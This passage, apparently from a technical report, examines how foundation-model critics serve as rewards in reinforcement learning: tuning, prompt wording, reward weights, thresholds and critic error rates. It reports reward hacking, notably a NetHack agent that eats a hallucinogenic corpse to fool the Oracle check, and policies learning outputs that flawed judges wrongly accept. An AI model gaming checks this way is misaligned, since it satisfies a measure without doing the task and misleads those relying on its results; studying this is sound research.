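Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which is highest when the policy chooses evenly among its actions, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. In a task that lasts a single step, the best policy chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(r(a)/\lambda)$. If two actions earn rewards that differ by 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the policy takes the better one 73% of the time. If the critic's scores were ten times larger, the policy would take the better one 99.995% of the time and hardly explore at all. Some versions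 of soft actor-critic adjust $\lambda$ during training to hold the entropy near a target, which removes most of the dependence on reward scale, but Rocamonde and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1 for MountainCar.

The reward's offset can matter too. In CartPole, a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Any reward that is always positive then teaches the policy to balance, because a longer episode collects more of it. A CLIP reward for an unrelated prompt would work as well as one for an upright pole, provided that its cosines were positive. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending so that the policy couldn't learn to balance just by prolonging the episode. Without that change, CartPole would have seemed to show that critics work very well without tuning.

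### Where the claim comes from

Rocamonde and colleagues report that standard algorithms learned most of the tasks in their study from CLIP rewards with "little to no prompt engineering or hyperparameter tuning". They took the algorithms from stable-baselines3, a widely used library, and kept most of its standard settings. In their main experiments, they used the first prompt they tried for each task.

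The appendix qualifies the claim about hyperparameters. All the humanoid runs share one set of values, which the team tuned in preliminary experiments on kneeling. The learning rate is twice the library's default, and the discount factor is below the default of 0.99. Learning began after 50,000 steps, and the algorithm then made 100 updates for every 100 steps in the simulator. For the two classic benchmarks, the team report minimal tuning in preliminary experiments. The other seven humanoid tasks used kneeling's settings unchanged, so they are better evidence that the critic needs little tuning than kneeling, this report's running example.

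| Task | Episodes judged successful |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues count the first five as learned. Four of those used settings from a different task, kneeling. This is impressive because the tasks differ so much from kneeling and, in cases like raising the arms and doing the splits, from each other. The same author judged every task by sorting each episode into one of five bins according to how long the robot held the pose. This method is crude, but the robot was on the floor doing the splits in all 100 episodes, so a generous rater could have done little to inflate that result.

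How the team chose which policies to judge matters more for tuning. For each task, they trained with four random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance events, and evaluated the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward across all four runs. This is a fair way to get a good policy, because it uses only the critic's own score, but it hides how often a run fails. If each run had only a one-in-three chance of success, the best of four would still succeed about 80% of the time, assuming CLIP gave the successful run the highest score. Most engineers wouldn't call a method easy to tune if it worked only once in three tries at its default settings.

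On the three remaining tasks, the team tried more prompts and hyperparameters but saw no major improvement. They suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the robot's feet are round. The other two poses look much like ordinary standing, and the team think CLIP can't tell them apart well enough. If so, a better learning rate would only help the policy reach the wrong pose sooner. Low sensitivity to settings is therefore not always a good sign, because a run whose critic can't recognise the goal will fail with almost any setting.

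The closest thing in the paper to a sensitivity test is an experiment with goal-baseline regularisation, the optional projection described earlier. The team trained policies at different values of its strength, $\alpha$. On CartPole and on a MountainCar with more realistic graphics, most values gave 100% success. On the three failed humanoid tasks, 0.2 did about as well as 0, and larger values did worse. However, the classic benchmarks are easy, and the appendix describes a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the hilltop in place of the removed endings. Read literally, this means that CLIP wasn't the only source of reward in those runs, so the extra rewards may partly explain why most values of $\alpha$ worked.

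### The size of the critic

In the same paper, the size of the critic matters more than any learning rate. Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with four CLIP models of increasing size, using two seeds for each. The three smaller models produced policies that never succeeded, and the largest produced one that succeeded every time.

The reward itself had improved much more gradually. To measure it without training a policy, the team used EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions. One was CLIP's cosine, and the other was an author's label of 1 for pictures that showed kneeling and 0 for pictures that didn't. In this simple case the distance is

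$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the cosine and the label. Perfect agreement gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, and no correlation gives about 0.71. Like GRPO's advantages, a correlation ignores scale and offset, so it measures how well the critic separates kneeling from everything else and not how large its scores are. The distance fell smoothly as the models grew, by about the same amount for each multiplication in size. Success jumped from 0 to 100% between the last two models, and nobody could have read the location of the jump off the smooth curve.

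The paper partly supports using a larger critic instead of tuning. However, the policies for all four critics used the settings that the team had tuned for kneeling, and the team don't report separate tuning for the smaller models. A smaller critic with more erratic scores might have worked at a lower learning rate or with more steps. The labelled pictures also came from a run with the largest model, so the distances describe how each critic scores the poses from that run. A policy trained on a smaller critic would reach other poses, where the ranking could be different.

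### Borrowed settings in four domains

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more widely by training policies on web-page tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They ran no hyperparameter search and took the settings for each domain from earlier work. They averaged every result over ten seeds, so none reflects only the best run.

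In each domain they compared four ways of getting a reward from a foundation model. The model could choose between pairs of observations (as in Motif), score an observation from 0 to 5, write reward code, or supply embeddings for computing cosine similarity. Llama 3 judged text, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, judged images. Only the pairwise choices gave a useful reward in all four domains. Direct scores came close on the web tasks, which are short, but fell well behind on NetHack. Cosine similarity did worst overall.

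The kneeling robot, however, did learn from a cosine. The cosine in the text domains came from a small sentence encoder, and Rocamonde and colleagues had found that even fairly large CLIP models failed where the largest succeeded, so the difference probably reflects the encoder's size as much as the design. Still, one design worked and another didn't with the same borrowed settings, so it isn't true in general that foundation-model critics need no tuning.

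Klissarov and colleagues also trained policies on each domain's human-designed reward. These policies scored 86.3 on average, against 89.93 with the critic's pairwise choices. They claim only that the critic is comparable, and the gap is too small to support a stronger claim. The critic's Meta-World score also took extra work. With PaliGemma as downloaded, the policy for pushing an object into a hole succeeded only 15% of the time. The team fine-tuned PaliGemma on pictures from the task with captions by GPT-4o, and about a hundred pairs were enough for a large gain. This required little data, but it is still tuning, applied to the critic instead of the policy. Replacing PaliGemma with a newer vision-language model from the Llama family also improved Meta-World results significantly, while the choice between two language models made little difference in the text domains.

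Klissarov and colleagues took their NetHack settings from Motif and their Meta-World settings from RL-VLM-F. Both projects had already trained policies on a foundation model's choices, so the borrowed settings already included any tuning this had required. The web and Wordle set-ups came from work with other kinds of reward, so they are a cleaner test of whether such a critic needs little tuning, and pairwise choices did well there too.

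The paper also gives a reason why such rewards might need little tuning. In DoorKey, a small grid-world puzzle, the agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and walk to a goal. The environment gives a single reward of 1 at the end. The reward learned from a language model's choices also rises when the agent picks up the key and when it opens the door, and a policy trained on it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps. Each of these rewards has to influence only the few actions before it. The discount factor and the amount of exploration should then matter less, because the policy no longer has to find the whole sequence by luck. A reward based on cosine similarity to a picture of the final state would probably help less, since fetching the key may take the agent further from the goal.

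In Wordle, the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal player. Such a reward already provides most of the information that the agent would otherwise have to learn in a value function. However, the experiments measure faster learning, which doesn't establish that little tuning is needed, because a policy could learn faster at one learning rate and still fail at another.

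### When a fixed reward is a handicap

A NetHack experiment in the same paper goes against part of the argument. Motif needed its count correction to stop the policy from looping. Counting is hard in many other environments, so Klissarov and colleagues tried to discourage repetition through the prompt instead. They showed the language model pairs of short sequences rather than single messages and steered it away from preferring repetitive ones.

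This matched the version with counts only when the reward network took the recent history as input, not just the current observation, and the language model kept judging fresh behaviour from the policy. Performance collapsed when the model's choices were collected once, before training. Klissarov and colleagues think the likely cause is that the policy changes often during training. The old comparisons presumably covered little of what the newer policy was doing.

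The language model stayed frozen in both versions, but the small network trained on its choices stayed frozen in only one. A fixed target makes learning easier only if it is still right for the policy's current behaviour, and a small network fitted to old data can stop being the right target long before the foundation model does.

### When the critic is one signal among several

Ye and colleagues report that their method reached an average success rate of 86% on five real-robot tasks after an hour of learning. At an hour per run, trying 25 settings would take 25 hours of supervised operation for each task, so needing little tuning matters a great deal on a real robot. In simulation, the method reached 100% success on seven of eight Meta-World tasks within 100,000 frames, and outperformed baselines trained with hand-designed rewards for a million frames.

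It is hard to say how much of this is due to the critic. Much of the speed could come from the proposed actions and the imitation of successful attempts, and in simulation no foundation model judged success. The results show that pretrained models can save a lot of robot time, but not whether a critic's reward works across a wider range of settings than a hand-made one.

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, using identical learning settings with and without the critic. Both versions used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The baseline learned from a hand-made reward that gave feedback throughout the task. The other version added a CLIP-based reward, which rose as the camera image became more like the goal sentence and less like the starting image. On a task where a four-legged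 robot walks to a target, the version with the critic learned faster and succeeded more often over two million steps. Its value-function loss was also smoother, and its policy updates had fewer spikes.

Smooth updates are what one would hope to see from a reward that tolerates different settings, since spikes are often how a slightly high learning rate ruins a run. But the critic's reward came on top of the hand-made one, so the experiment says nothing about leaving the hand-made one out. And adding it created a new weight to choose. Part of the CLIP reward is a bonus that switches on near completion:

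$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta \, \sigma\big(k(\Phi - \tau)\big)\,(1 + \Delta\Phi)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the CLIP-based measure of progress, $\Delta\Phi$ is its latest increase (or zero if it fell), $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for $\beta$ and got the most reliable results with 0.1. They call proper calibration of the scale "crucial", which suggests that this reward does need tuning. Elsewhere in the paper they recommend a default of 0.5, which is well outside the range they tested.

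The threshold $\tau$ has a similar problem. The recommended values are $\tau = 0.7$ and $k = 10$, but their measure of progress, $\Phi$, is 0.7 times the image's cosine with the goal sentence minus 0.3 times its cosine with the starting image. Cosines of 0.3 and 0.8, which are plausible for CLIP, give $\Phi = -0.03$, and the bonus is then less than a thousandth of its full size. Since changing $\beta$ did affect their runs, they presumably used another threshold or rescaled the cosines. Either way, the critic's raw scores had to be matched to a formula designed for a different range, which pretraining does not do automatically.

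Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, met the same difficulty with a written reward rather than a critic in the sense used here. They had GPT-4o break a task into a chart of sub-goals, with a reward for reaching each one, and write code to detect when the agent got there. The agent received these rewards in addition to the environment's own. On the Meta-World tasks, the first set of values led the robot to grasp the object but never move it to its destination. The sub-goals were fine, but a person had to rescale some of the rewards. They credit "careful hyperparameter tuning" for the high success rate on one task, placing a puck on a shelf.

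GPT-4o correctly identified what mattered but misjudged how much each part mattered. Separate numbers for each sub-goal are a set of weights, so one would expect the old tuning problem to remain here. A critic that compares whole observations avoids the problem because it never gives each sub-goal its own number.

### Success at default settings

Rocamonde, Klissarov, Zhang and their colleagues all report good policies from settings that they had changed little or not at all. These results are useful to anyone who wants to try the method, but they don't show that the settings matter less. Suppose an engineer tries ten learning rates with both a critic's reward and a hand-made one. The critic's reward works at three of them and the hand-made reward at six. If the library's default is among the three, researchers who tried only the default would report that the critic needed no tuning, although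 its reward was more sensitive to the learning rate. Papers in which the default failed are also less likely to be published.

Telling these cases apart requires varying the learning settings under both rewards and counting how many work. None of these three papers does this. Rocamonde and colleagues varied the projection strength and the size of the critic, and Zhang and colleagues varied the bonus and how often they called CLIP, but these are settings of the reward. The claim that foundation-model critics need little tuning therefore rests on reports of success at default or borrowed settings rather than on measured sensitivity.

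The exact result about scale holds for GRPO, which people mostly use to train language models on the scores of a judge or a rule, but none of the runs in this section used GRPO. Klissarov and colleagues comment on sensitivity only once, about language models used as policies. When they trained a language model by reinforcement learning to choose the actions itself, it reached 9% success after a million samples, against 72% for a policy trained on the critic's choices, and they found it highly sensitive to hyperparameters. A well-behaved reward may help little when the policy is this hard to train.

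## What still has to be set by hand?

With a foundation-model critic, engineers no longer have to set the weights of a hand-written reward formula. But they still have to choose what input the critic gets, how to describe the task to it, how much its reward counts relative to any other reward, and which scores to accept. If part of the critic needs training, they also have to choose the settings for that training. Some of these choices have determined whether a policy learned its task at all, so tuning has partly moved from the formula to the critic. But many of them are easier to get right than a learning rate, because engineers can test them before training a policy.

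### What the critic sees

The kneeling robot's 100% success rate depended on two changes to the picture. Rocamonde and colleagues gave the robot and its surroundings more realistic colours. They also replaced the stock camera, which follows the robot and can make some poses impossible to judge, with a fixed one that points slightly downwards. They trained kneeling policies with and without these changes.

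| Textures | Camera | Episodes judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | 91% |
| Realistic | Moved | 100% |

The robot's body and the task were the same in all three runs. Most of the gain came with the textures, but the team doesn't report a run with the moved camera and the original textures. The camera alone might therefore have helped more than the last row suggests. The team thinks realistic scenes work better because they are closer to the pictures CLIP learned from.

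MountainCar is a similar case. With the benchmark's plain graphics, CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place but was badly shaped elsewhere, and the team couldn't train a successful policy. They then added textures to the mountain and the car. Combined with goal-baseline regularisation, the textures made the reward rise much as the hill does, and training succeeded.

In a simulator, an engineer can repaint the scene for the critic without changing the policy's task. A real scene is harder to repaint, but the critic can still have its own camera. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used separate cameras for the policy and the critic in a simulated task where a robot arm puts a can into a container. The policy used a small image from a camera on the gripper, and the critic used a larger image from a camera outside the robot.

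Researchers must also choose how many frames to give a critic that judges video. Gumbsch and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with about eight billion parameters, five evenly spaced frames from an episode and had it output 1 for success or 0 for failure. They tested alternatives on two simulated tasks, pushing a mug under a coffee machine and closing a box. Policies did worse when the critic received the whole video or only the last frame. They also did worse when the critic explained its verdict or had a successful demonstration for comparison. A critic four times larger did not substantially improve the results.

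Surprisingly, more frames, an explanation and an example all made the results worse. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that longer inputs make the task harder for the model. They compared these versions by training policies on each one with five random seeds, the same compute-heavy kind of search that people use to tune learning rates.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The wording of the task can change a policy's whole strategy. The clearest example comes from Motif, which turns Llama 2's choices between NetHack messages into a reward. Klissarov and colleagues used it to train an agent to find the Oracle, a character in one branch of the dungeon, more than five levels down. The environment gives a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing before that. With Motif's reward added, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on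 this task without human demonstrations.

The team examined the agent's play and found that it almost never went past the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game, so the agent then approached a monster and, unusually, did not attack it. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The environment only checks whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

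Agents trained only on the environment's reward did not find this trick, and those trained only on Motif's reward generally played sensibly. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to unwanted behaviour when combined.

The published message lists suggest how this could happen. Motif's highest-scoring messages include announcements of kills and offers to eat a corpse, so its reward would have encouraged most of the skills that the trick requires. The environment's reward then strongly reinforced the trick, because its weight on this task was 10 and Motif's was 0.1. One success earned 500, while a message with a score of 1.6 earned 0.16 the first time it appeared.

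Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the prompt for Llama 2 while keeping its meaning almost the same. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show "improvement with respect to the goal" instead of "progress towards the goal". The agent trained on Llama 2's new choices went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle.

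Neither prompt mentions hallucination, and the difference would have been hard to predict from reading them. Testing the prompts on the task of maximising the game score wouldn't have revealed it either, because the rewording made no significant difference there. The team think this is because many ways of playing earn points, but only a few satisfy the Oracle check.

The agent exploited a flaw in the environment's check, and the direct repair is to fix that check. A separate experiment did this by counting success only when the agent stood by the Oracle without hallucinating. Motif still made progress on this version, though with a lower success rate.

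Deliberate changes to the prompt had more predictable effects. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about what to value, an instruction to prefer gold led to 106% more gold, and one to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. An instruction to go down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. An engineer can therefore steer the policy with a sentence, but two sentences with the same meaning may produce different policies.

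### Choosing the wording from demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues automate the choice of wording with a method called Demo2Reward. It needs a few recordings of a person or a scripted controller doing the task correctly. The team used three in simulation and ten on a real robot. A person marks the frames in which the task is complete. The program then makes clips that all start at the recording's first frame, each one frame longer than the last, so a recording of 100 frames yields 100 labelled clips. Most of them end before the task is done, so they help detect a critic that signals success too early.

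A second vision-language model, the meta-critic, rewrites the instruction. It receives the current wording, one demonstration, the critic's error rates and up to five clips that the critic misjudged. The critic grades all the clips again under the new wording, and the program keeps the new wording if it raises this objective:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{O}}(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + \lambda\, \text{TPR}(p), \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

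Here $p$ is the instruction, TPR is the true-positive rate, and TNR is the true-negative rate, the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects (1 minus the false-positive rate). The program repeats this for 100 steps.

The original instruction for the can task described the can, the bin and the four containers, and told the robot to place the can in the right one. Under the final instruction, an episode counts as a success only if the can sits stably inside a compartment and the gripper has let go and stopped moving. The table shows the effect on this task and three others.

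| Task | True-positive rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into a container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Nut onto a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Box pulled with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Square nut onto a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

Because $\lambda$ is small, the search objective depends almost entirely on false positives. On the can task, the objective rose from $0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749$ to $1 + 0.007 = 1.007$. But an instruction that made the critic answer 0 to everything would score 1.000, nearly as high as the winning instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it reaches such an instruction, so they run it ten times, using two different meta-critics, and keep the best result.

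The choice of $\lambda$ also affects which wording the search selects. With $\lambda = 1$, the original can instruction would score 1.739 and the new one 1.688, so the search would select the original. The two tie when $\lambda$ is about 0.84. With Demo2Reward, a person therefore has to choose how much a missed success matters compared with a false one instead of choosing the wording, which is easier to reason about.

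The rates in the table come from the same few demonstrations that the search used, so they probably overstate how well the new wordings work. The unfinished clips are also the early parts of successful attempts, so they don't include a can that has fallen on the floor or the strange positions that a half-trained policy might reach. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could overfit to the demonstrations if the visual conditions change later.

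The policies are better evidence that the method works. On four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the new wordings raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-made check of the gripper's position. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original wording. This result is an average of only three runs, but both wordings were tested with the same frozen critic.

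### The weight on the critic's reward

When the environment supplies a reward too, someone has to set its weight relative to the critic's. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, built a successor to Motif called ONI. It labels messages while the agent plays, so it doesn't need Motif's dataset of earlier games. Its total reward is

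$$\bar{r} = r + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

where $r$ is the environment's reward, $r_{\text{int}}$ is the reward from the language model's labels, and $\beta$ is the weight.

ONI comes in three versions. The retrieval version stores Llama's label for each message, helpful or unhelpful, and reuses it when the message appears again. The classification version trains a small network to predict these labels, and the ranking version learns from choices between messages, as Motif does.

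| Version | $\beta$ when the task is the game score | $\beta$ on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Classification | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Zheng and colleagues found these values by training policies with different ones. The retrieval and classification versions did better with a larger $\beta$ on tasks with rare rewards and with a smaller $\beta$ on the game score. The ranking version was less sensitive to $\beta$. The best weight therefore depends on both the task and how the system turns the language model's answers into numbers.

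The values are easy to misread because the team also multiplies the environment's reward by 0.1 for the game score and by 10 for the other tasks. With the classification version, the environment's weight equals the critic's on the game score but is 25 times larger on the other tasks. On those tasks, the environment's reward is zero until the agent succeeds, so for most of training there is no environment reward to balance against the critic's. $\beta$ probably matters there because it sets the size of the critic's reward relative to the entropy bonus.

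Klissarov and colleagues varied the weight that Motif gives to the game score, which is the environment's reward. Agents performed best when this weight and the weight on the critic's reward were about equal, at around 0.1. As the game score's weight grew, performance tended to fall towards that of an agent trained without the critic. A badly chosen weight can therefore cancel the benefit of a good critic, and checking the critic's verdicts would not reveal the cause.

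### Where the cut lies

If a critic outputs a probability, someone may also have to choose the threshold for acceptance. In the earlier example of a mathematics judge, the same answer scored 0.88 before calibration and 0.60 after it, so it would pass a threshold of 0.8 only before calibration. Copying a threshold from another project is therefore risky unless the critic and its calibration are the same.

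The threshold mattered little in ONI. Zheng and colleagues varied it around its default of 0.5 in the classification version, and also removed it and used the probability itself as the reward. Performance on the four NetHack tasks stayed about the same. They explain that the classifier's outputs moved close to 0 or 1 during training because each distinct message has only one label. With almost no scores in the middle, the exact threshold makes little difference. Motif also worked with a wide range of thresholds on the game score.

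A threshold can't fix a critic that ranks behaviour badly. RoboReward scores a robot's video from 1 to 5. Gumbsch and colleagues tried the raw scores, the scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a threshold that counted 4 and 5 as success. None of these led to consistent success on the mug or box task. They suspect that RoboReward, which was trained on real robots, transfers poorly to their simulator.

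A critic that can only reply 1 or 0 has no numerical threshold, but the wording of its instructions still sets how strict it is. One of Demo2Reward's instructions for the mug task accepts any overlap between the mug and the area under the spout, while another requires the mug to be fully under the machine. Under one of the box instructions, the critic must answer 1 when in doubt.

### Critics that need training

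Fine-tuning a critic, or training a small network to copy its judgements, brings back ordinary training settings. Motif trained its reward network for ten passes over the labelled pairs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and held back a fifth of the pairs to see when the loss had levelled off. ONI's classifier uses a learning rate ten times higher. Because ONI trains its network while the agent plays, it also needs a rule for when to update. Until 25,000 labels have arrived, the network gets only a few updates for each new batch, so that it doesn't overfit to the first labels.

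ONI's retrieval version needs none of these settings because it trains no network, and it often did nearly as well as the classifier. But it gives no reward for a message without a label. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, its performance fell sharply, while the classifier's stayed about the same. The classifier therefore needs more settings but can work with far fewer labels.

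Some of the settings that still have to be chosen by hand are easy to miss. The ranking version of ONI draws pairs of messages from a pool and asks Llama to choose between them. The agent learned when duplicates were left in the pool, but failed to learn when they were removed. Zheng and colleagues think this is because removing duplicates made the blank message, which the agent sees very often, one of about 70,000 equally likely messages. Only about one pair in 35,000 would have included it, so the network had little chance to learn what the most common screens were worth.

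An engineer can avoid these settings by using a critic that another team has fine-tuned, but then depends on that team's data. RoboReward is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which Gumbsch and colleagues used frozen. On their simulated tasks, the frozen model produced some successful policies even with the original wording, while RoboReward produced no meaningful ones. The comparison isn't exact, since RoboReward watched whole videos and gave scores from 1 to 5, but it shows that robotics training doesn't guarantee a better critic for a particular robot task.

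### Checking a choice before training

An engineer can find out whether a critic recognises a finished task by testing it on labelled examples, without training a policy. Ten runs of Demo2Reward with 100 steps each test up to 1,000 wordings. With three demonstrations of 100 frames each, that takes about 300,000 short verdicts from the critic. Engineers can test camera angles, textures and cuts in the same way.

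Labelled clips can't show which value of $\beta$ is right, because that depends on the other reward and on how the policy learns. They probably wouldn't have exposed the hallucination trick either, since Llama 2's choices between messages could look reasonable under both prompts.

Reading an instruction is a less reliable test of it than it seems. One of Demo2Reward's instructions describes a blue stick as red, and Gumbsch and colleagues argue that such errors can help because they match how the model perceives the scene. Two of the instructions for closing a box with its cover include a check that the box is off the table, which isn't part of the task. A careful reader would have rejected both, but the policies trained with them succeeded about as often as those trained with the more sensible wording.

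## How accurate must a critic be for training on it to help?

If a critic's errors are random, it only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones for training on it to help. But real critics' errors are rarely purely random, and training on some critics that are right most of the time has still made policies worse. An engineer therefore can't tell from a critic's error rates on labelled examples alone whether it is accurate enough to train on.

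### The arithmetic of random errors

Take a judge with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. Suppose that its errors are random, so the chance of acceptance depends only on whether an answer is right and not on anything else about it. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. A perfect judge would give 1 and 0, so the errors have shrunk the difference from 1 to 0.7. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index:

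$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Now suppose the policy gets only 10% of its answers right. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong. This sounds fatal, but a right answer is still four and a half times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. Let $p$ be the share of right answers and $m$ the mean reward. The average right and wrong answers then differ from the mean by

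$$\text{TPR} - m = (1-p)\,J, \qquad \text{FPR} - m = -p\,J, \qquad m = \text{FPR} + pJ$$

With a perfect judge, right answers would average $1-p$ above the mean reward and wrong ones $p$ below it. Random errors multiply both gaps by $J$. In the example, this shrinks the gap from 0.9 to 0.63 for right answers and from 0.1 to 0.07 for wrong ones. The policy still improves, but more slowly. At $J = 0$ it learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers.

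*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models, including rewards from rules, software tests and judges. Some of the experiments fit this arithmetic well. In one, the researchers reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, which gives an average $J$ of 0.2. The policy still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when trained with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, so that the average $J$ was 0, the policy didn't learn.

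Other results fit the formula less well. In the same study, a Llama model with eight billion parameters collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. The formula describes the average update to the policy, but a real run starts from a particular model and has a limited number of steps, and it can fail before its updates average out.

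### Strict and lenient critics

Two critics with the same $J$ can make opposite kinds of mistake. A strict critic that accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.3, and so does a lenient critic that accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones.

GRPO treats them differently because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards of 1 and 0 in a large group, this is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, so the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is

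$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

| Critic | TPR | FPR | Gap if the policy is right 10% of the time | Gap if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| The judge above | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.58 | 1.86 |
| Strict | 0.3 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.68 |
| Lenient | 1 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 1.76 |

On hard questions, the strict critic's signal is more than twice as strong as the lenient critic's. Nearly all the answers are wrong, and the lenient critic accepts some of them at random, which inflates the standard deviation. On easy questions, the lenient critic's signal is stronger, because the strict critic inflates the standard deviation by accepting some right answers and rejecting others at random. Although the strict critic misses 70% of right answers, its signal on hard questions is slightly stronger than that of the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.2.

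Gupta and Joshi cite a test of this comparison in code generation. With $J$ fixed at 0.3, a policy trained on rewards whose errors were mostly false negatives scored 16.0, and one trained on rewards whose errors were mostly false positives scored 14.6. Training on clean rewards gave 20.8. These scores suggest that the problems were hard for the policy, so the arithmetic predicts the right order, but the 1.4-point difference is small next to the 4.8 and 6.2 points that the two policies lost relative to clean rewards.

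### Errors with a pattern

Suppose the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 accepts every answer that contains one particular mistake, such as forgetting to convert minutes to hours, and rejects all other wrong answers. The policy makes this mistake 18% of the time.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, patterned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
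| Forgets to convert | 18% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong in another way | 72% | 0.2 | 0 |

The judge still accepts 18 of the 90 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate, $J$ and accuracy on a test set of such answers are unchanged. But the policy that earns the most reward is one that is always right if the errors are random, and one that always omits the conversion if they are patterned. Longer training makes up for random errors but makes the policy worse when the errors are patterned.

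Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Most errors made by real critics are systematic. Rules for checking mathematics reject correct answers written in an unexpected notation, while language-model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and one judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

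Some systematic errors do little damage. In one study, fixing a rule that rejected some correct answers raised the policy's final score only from 51.82 to 54.46. In another, incomplete software tests passed some wrong programs, which raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The damage seems to depend mostly on whether the policy can learn to produce the answers that the critic wrongly accepts, and some policies do learn this.

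### Wrong reference answers

Even a flawless judge that compares each answer with a reference can give the wrong reward if the reference is wrong. It then rejects every right answer and accepts any answer that repeats the error, so $J$ is negative for that question. Several papers had claimed that training tolerates wrong references. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that, on MATH-500, a policy trained entirely on wrong reference answers scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers.

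Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data behind that claim. The wrong references were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic check had marked as incorrect. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. For some problems the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and in other cases the check failed to match a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer, compared the supposedly wrong references with that list, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data as correct or doubtful, and kept 12,769 problems with references that were really wrong.

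The same Qwen model, trained with GRPO on the cleaned set of wrong references, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct references, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Five newer algorithms, including one designed to correct for noisy rewards and given the true error rate, didn't close the gap when half the references were wrong.

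This seems to contradict the experiment with reversed rewards, where the policy lost less than four points with 40% of the questions affected. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error. The wrong references were mistakes that the model tends to make, so it could match them easily. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average reward was 149% higher on the wrong references than on the correct ones. The policy was rewarded for errors it already tended to make, and that tendency can carry over to new questions.

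Real mistakes by human annotators had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. They trained five models on each version, and accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the uncorrected one.

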